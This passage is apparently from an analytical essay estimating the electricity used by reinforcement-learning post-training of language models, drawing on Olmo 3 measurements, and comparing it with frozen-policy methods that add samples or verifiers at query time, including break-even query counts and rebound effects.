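Processor-hours are a better starting point, because anyone who knows the average power can convert them into energy:

$$E = H \times P \times s \times \text{PUE}$$

Here $H$ is the number of processor-hours and $P$ is the average power of one processor in kilowatts. The factor $s$ accounts for the rest of the computing equipment. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the data centre's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and other losses.

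Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, used this method for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They sampled the power of each graphics processor several times a second, then multiplied by 1.74 to account for the other equipment and by a PUE of 1.2. They measured only the processor power directly. The 1.74 is a general estimate from Epoch AI, and the PUE came from the data centre's operator.

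The final post-training of Olmo 3 32B Think, the larger reasoning model, took 96,561 processor-hours and used about 98,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh). That is 1.02 kWh per processor-hour, which implies an average of about 490 watts per processor. Nvidia rates these H100 processors at up to 700 watts, so an estimate from rated power would have been over 40% too high.

At the same rate, ReTool's 20,000 processor-hours of training would use about 20,400 kWh. On the grid that supplied Olmo 3, generating that electricity would emit 6.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than one US home's electricity use causes in a year. The real figure could be lower, because a rental price of $0.50 an hour suggests less powerful processors than H100s. One such run uses a small fraction of the 12.3 million kWh that Morrison and colleagues estimate for all of Olmo 3's development. To argue that fine-tuning is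 unsustainable, one would have to consider how many runs people make.

Some runs are far smaller. *Learning to Refine* (2025) reports about 4.6 kWh for a GRPO run that trained a small set of added weights for 11.5 hours on one H100. That is an average of 400 watts, a round number that may have been assumed rather than measured.

### Most of the electricity goes into rollouts

The energy argument is based on the assumption that the weight update is the energy-intensive part of training, and a count of arithmetic operations seems to support this. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a standard approximation for a model with $N$ parameters. For each token, GRPO needs about $2N$ operations for generation, $6N$ for the update, and $2N$ to run the reference model for the KL penalty, so generation is only a fifth of the total.

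However, generating rollouts took 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to Olmo 3 32B Think. In the reinforcement learning of the non-reasoning version, 32B Instruct, rollouts took 3,575 kWh and updates took 768 kWh (18% of the total).

The two counts differ because a model generates a rollout one token at a time. For each token, the processor must reread the model's weights from memory, so it draws a lot of power while doing relatively little arithmetic. An update processes whole rollouts at once. In the Olmo 3 runs, the processors that generated rollouts drew an estimated 600 watts each. Those that made the updates drew 130 to 220 watts, because they spent about three quarters of their time waiting for rollouts.

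Post-training the Olmo reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as post-training the Olmo Instruct model, mostly because its rollouts were long. They averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the reasoning model's training used about 33 times as many tokens as the Instruct model's.

A method that removes only the labels still generates all these rollouts. Training-Free GRPO removes the updates as well, but most of its saving probably comes from generating far fewer rollouts. It generates 1,500 (100 problems, five attempts each, three rounds), whereas one pass through the DAPO collection with eight attempts per problem generates 136,000. A GRPO run with 1,500 rollouts would also use little electricity, though it might not improve the model much.

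Developers can also save energy without giving up weight updates. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, lowered processor clock speeds during GRPO. In their best reported example, which used separate H100s for rollouts and updates, this reduced energy per training token by 28.2% and slowed training by only 0.4%. Slowing the processors only while they waited still saved 13.2% on the same workload.

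Running processors more slowly doesn't always save more energy. At the lowest speeds in a smaller version of this test, training slowed by 35% and the energy saving was only 8%, because every processor had to stay on for longer. The team also built a controller that searches for good speeds during training. In eight comparisons, it saved between 4.1% and 16.9% of the energy, after accounting for the energy used by the search.

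These figures come from energy counters in the graphics processors and exclude the rest of the data centre. Each comparison of the controller used one pair of runs, so a small effect on learning could have gone undetected. Even so, the controller's largest saving is close to the 18% that all the weight updates took in the Olmo 3 Instruct run.

### Energy per token

Comparing a training run with the queries that follow requires the energy per generated token. Morrison and colleagues don't report this, but it can be calculated from their figures. For the Think model, 87% of 98,464 kWh is about 85,700 kWh. Dividing that by the 18.7 billion tokens used in the updates gives 16.5 joules per token (a joule is one watt for one second). The same calculation for the Instruct model gives 22.8 joules per token.

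Both values include the data centre's overhead. Without it, they would be about 8 and 11 joules. The values may be higher than the actual energy per generated token, because a training system can discard some rollouts before the update. But they come from real training runs, and Morrison and colleagues describe the energy per token as comparable to that of ordinary use.

Published values for energy per token are often hard to compare because researchers count different tokens. Sharma and colleagues count only the response tokens that contribute to the update. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) divides energy by all tokens processed, and *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) divides it by useful output tokens. A query with a long prompt and a short answer would look efficient per token processed but inefficient per useful output token. *Position* (2026) calls for studies to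 report joules per token together with the power the data centre delivers after overhead.

Energy per token also depends on how the model runs. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* relates it to the amount of data the hardware reads and the time each token takes. A busy server can read the weights once for many requests, so it uses less energy per token than a server handling one request at a time.

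Energy use also depends on the model and the number of tokens. In *Measured Joules, Learned Routes* (2026), average energy per answer on the same 913 questions ranged from about 92 joules to over 5,000, depending on the model. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) limited reasoning to 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens and measured energy with the processor's counter. More reasoning didn't always produce enough extra correct answers to justify the energy, and the shortest limit sometimes gave the most correct answers per joule.

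At 16.5 joules per token, five samples of 2,000 tokens each would use 165,000 joules, or about 0.046 kWh. This is an estimate for a model like Olmo 3 32B. The measured energy could differ because samples of the same question can share the processing of the prompt.

At the same rate, generating the 6.6 million output tokens behind Training-Free GRPO's written lessons would take roughly 30 kWh, compared with 20,400 kWh for training ReTool. This estimate leaves out 38 million input tokens, and DeepSeek's model is different from Olmo 3. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the lessons would still need far less energy than the training. The argument is therefore probably right about the learning stage, although nobody measured the energy that stage used.

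### How many queries equal a training run

The lessons or extra samples add energy to each later query, so the saving shrinks with use. A token count from He and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how quickly. They give 6.66 billion tokens for a standard reinforcement-learning run, but the calculation behind that figure covers seven models:

$$7{,}000 \times 8 \times 17{,}000 \times 7 = 6.66 \text{ billion}$$

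Multiplying tokens per rollout, rollouts per problem, the number of problems and the number of models gives about 952 million tokens for one run. Even this is probably too high, because the assumed 7,000 tokens per rollout is close to the maximum allowed, and many rollouts will have been shorter.

Suppose a frozen-policy method generates four extra samples of 2,000 tokens for each query. It will have generated as many extra tokens as the training run after

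$$\frac{952{,}000{,}000}{4 \times 2{,}000} = 119{,}000 \text{ queries}$$

Using 6.66 billion for a single run would give 832,500 queries, which is seven times too many.

This calculation doesn't need a value for energy per token. If the same model runs on the same hardware with similarly full batches, each token takes about the same energy in training and in use, so the value cancels. If answering queries takes twice as much energy per token, because the server is often half empty, the calculation gives half as many queries.

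The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Queries until the energy is equal |
|---|---|
| Rollouts only, at maximum length | 119,000 |
| Rollouts average half the maximum length | 59,500 |
| Weight updates take 18% of the run's energy | 145,000 |
| The trained model's answers are 2,000 tokens longer | 159,000 |
| Experiments and failed runs are 91% to 93% of the total | 1.3 to 1.7 million |
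| A verifier writes 240 analyses of 500 tokens per query | 7,400 |

The weight updates make a fairly small difference to energy use, much smaller than experiments do. Morrison and colleagues found that 91% to 93% of the computation for reinforcement learning went into development, such as testing different rewards and settings, and the rest into the final runs. A developer who avoids reinforcement learning also avoids that work, but frozen-policy methods need experiments too, and a fair comparison would count the experiments for both approaches.

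The verifier can account for most of the frozen method's extra energy use. If each of the 240 evaluations in LLM-as-a-Verifier's standard setting includes a 500-token analysis, the verifier generates 120,000 tokens per query, 15 times as many as the four extra samples. If it also uses as much energy per token as the policy, the frozen method matches the training run's energy use after only 7,400 queries.

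That estimate still leaves out the energy the model would use to read its input, which across the 240 evaluations is about 960,000 tokens of answers, plus the task and instructions. Reading takes less energy per token than writing because the model can process many tokens at once, but this many tokens could still add a lot. With a majority vote, the model doesn't have to read the answers or write evaluations.

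### When avoiding training saves energy

Avoiding training can save a lot of energy when a model answers few queries. With 10,000 queries, the four extra samples per query add 80 million tokens, about a twelfth of the tokens in one training run's rollouts. The saving depends on choosing the answers with little computation, since the verifier in the table would bring the total to 1.28 billion tokens and use more energy than training.

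Heavy use reverses the result. A million queries with four extra samples each add 8 billion tokens, about eight times as many as the training rollouts. Even with the updates included, training would use only about a seventh as much energy as the extra samples. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites an estimate that answering queries accounts for up to 90% of a model's life-cycle energy. That figure applies to heavily used models, where extra sampling multiplies the largest part of their energy use.

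This holds only if the trained model produces equally good answers with one sample and keeps them short. Training on hard problems can teach a model to reason at length. If its answers grow by 8,000 tokens, each one takes as much extra energy as the frozen policy's four samples, and the trained model would never save enough energy to offset its training.

Training the policy on self-assessed rewards, however, still requires rollouts and weight updates. TTRL replaces the answer key with a majority vote, but a run of the same length uses practically the same electricity, because comparing an answer with the vote takes no less work than comparing it with a key. Adding a separate judge would increase electricity use.

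Removing human labels directly saves only the electricity people would have used while labelling. For example, if people spent 10 minutes on each of DAPO's 17,000 answers using 50-watt laptops, the laptops would use about 142 kWh, less than 0.2% of the energy for Olmo 3 32B Think's final post-training. That amount would matter for a run as small as the one in *Learning to Refine*, which used much less energy than Olmo's post-training. For large runs, the argument for removing labels has to be about money and time.

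Label-free training might save energy indirectly by helping developers choose which model to train. The collapse-step test that He and colleagues propose took 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, while fully training them took 6.66 billion. A developer who ran the test and then trained only the model it ranked best would generate about 2.1 billion tokens, 68% fewer than training all seven, but this works only if the test picks the right model.

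### Whether cheaper verification leads to more sampling

Efficiency gains can also lead people to use a method more, which economists call a *rebound effect*. Suppose a better verifier cuts the energy needed to generate and check one sample by 40%. A user who then switches from five samples to ten uses 20% more energy than before.

There are good reasons to expect some increase. A good verifier makes it worth generating more samples, because extra samples are of little use to someone who can't tell which is best. Cheaper checking could also make NOPO more practical, because its gains depend on choosing from many attempts.

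Other incentives discourage extra sampling. Each additional sample helps less than the one before, and users have to wait and pay for it. If the verifier makes systematic mistakes, more samples give it more chances to select a convincing wrong answer. The increase in sampling may therefore be too small to cancel the original saving.

There is little direct evidence on whether cheaper verification increases total energy use. The development of Olmo 3 is a loose parallel. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs made up 82% of its computation, compared with about 50% in their earlier study of other models, and that total emissions were more than eight times as high. They attribute the growth to larger models and a more complex process with more stages to test, so it isn't evidence that cheaper verification increased energy use. They also expect that using language models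 to automate such experiments could increase the total further.

A provider could test the rebound effect more directly by recording how many samples customers generate for similar tasks before and after verification becomes cheaper. It would also need to record the number of tasks, because people may start using a model for work they previously considered too expensive to check.
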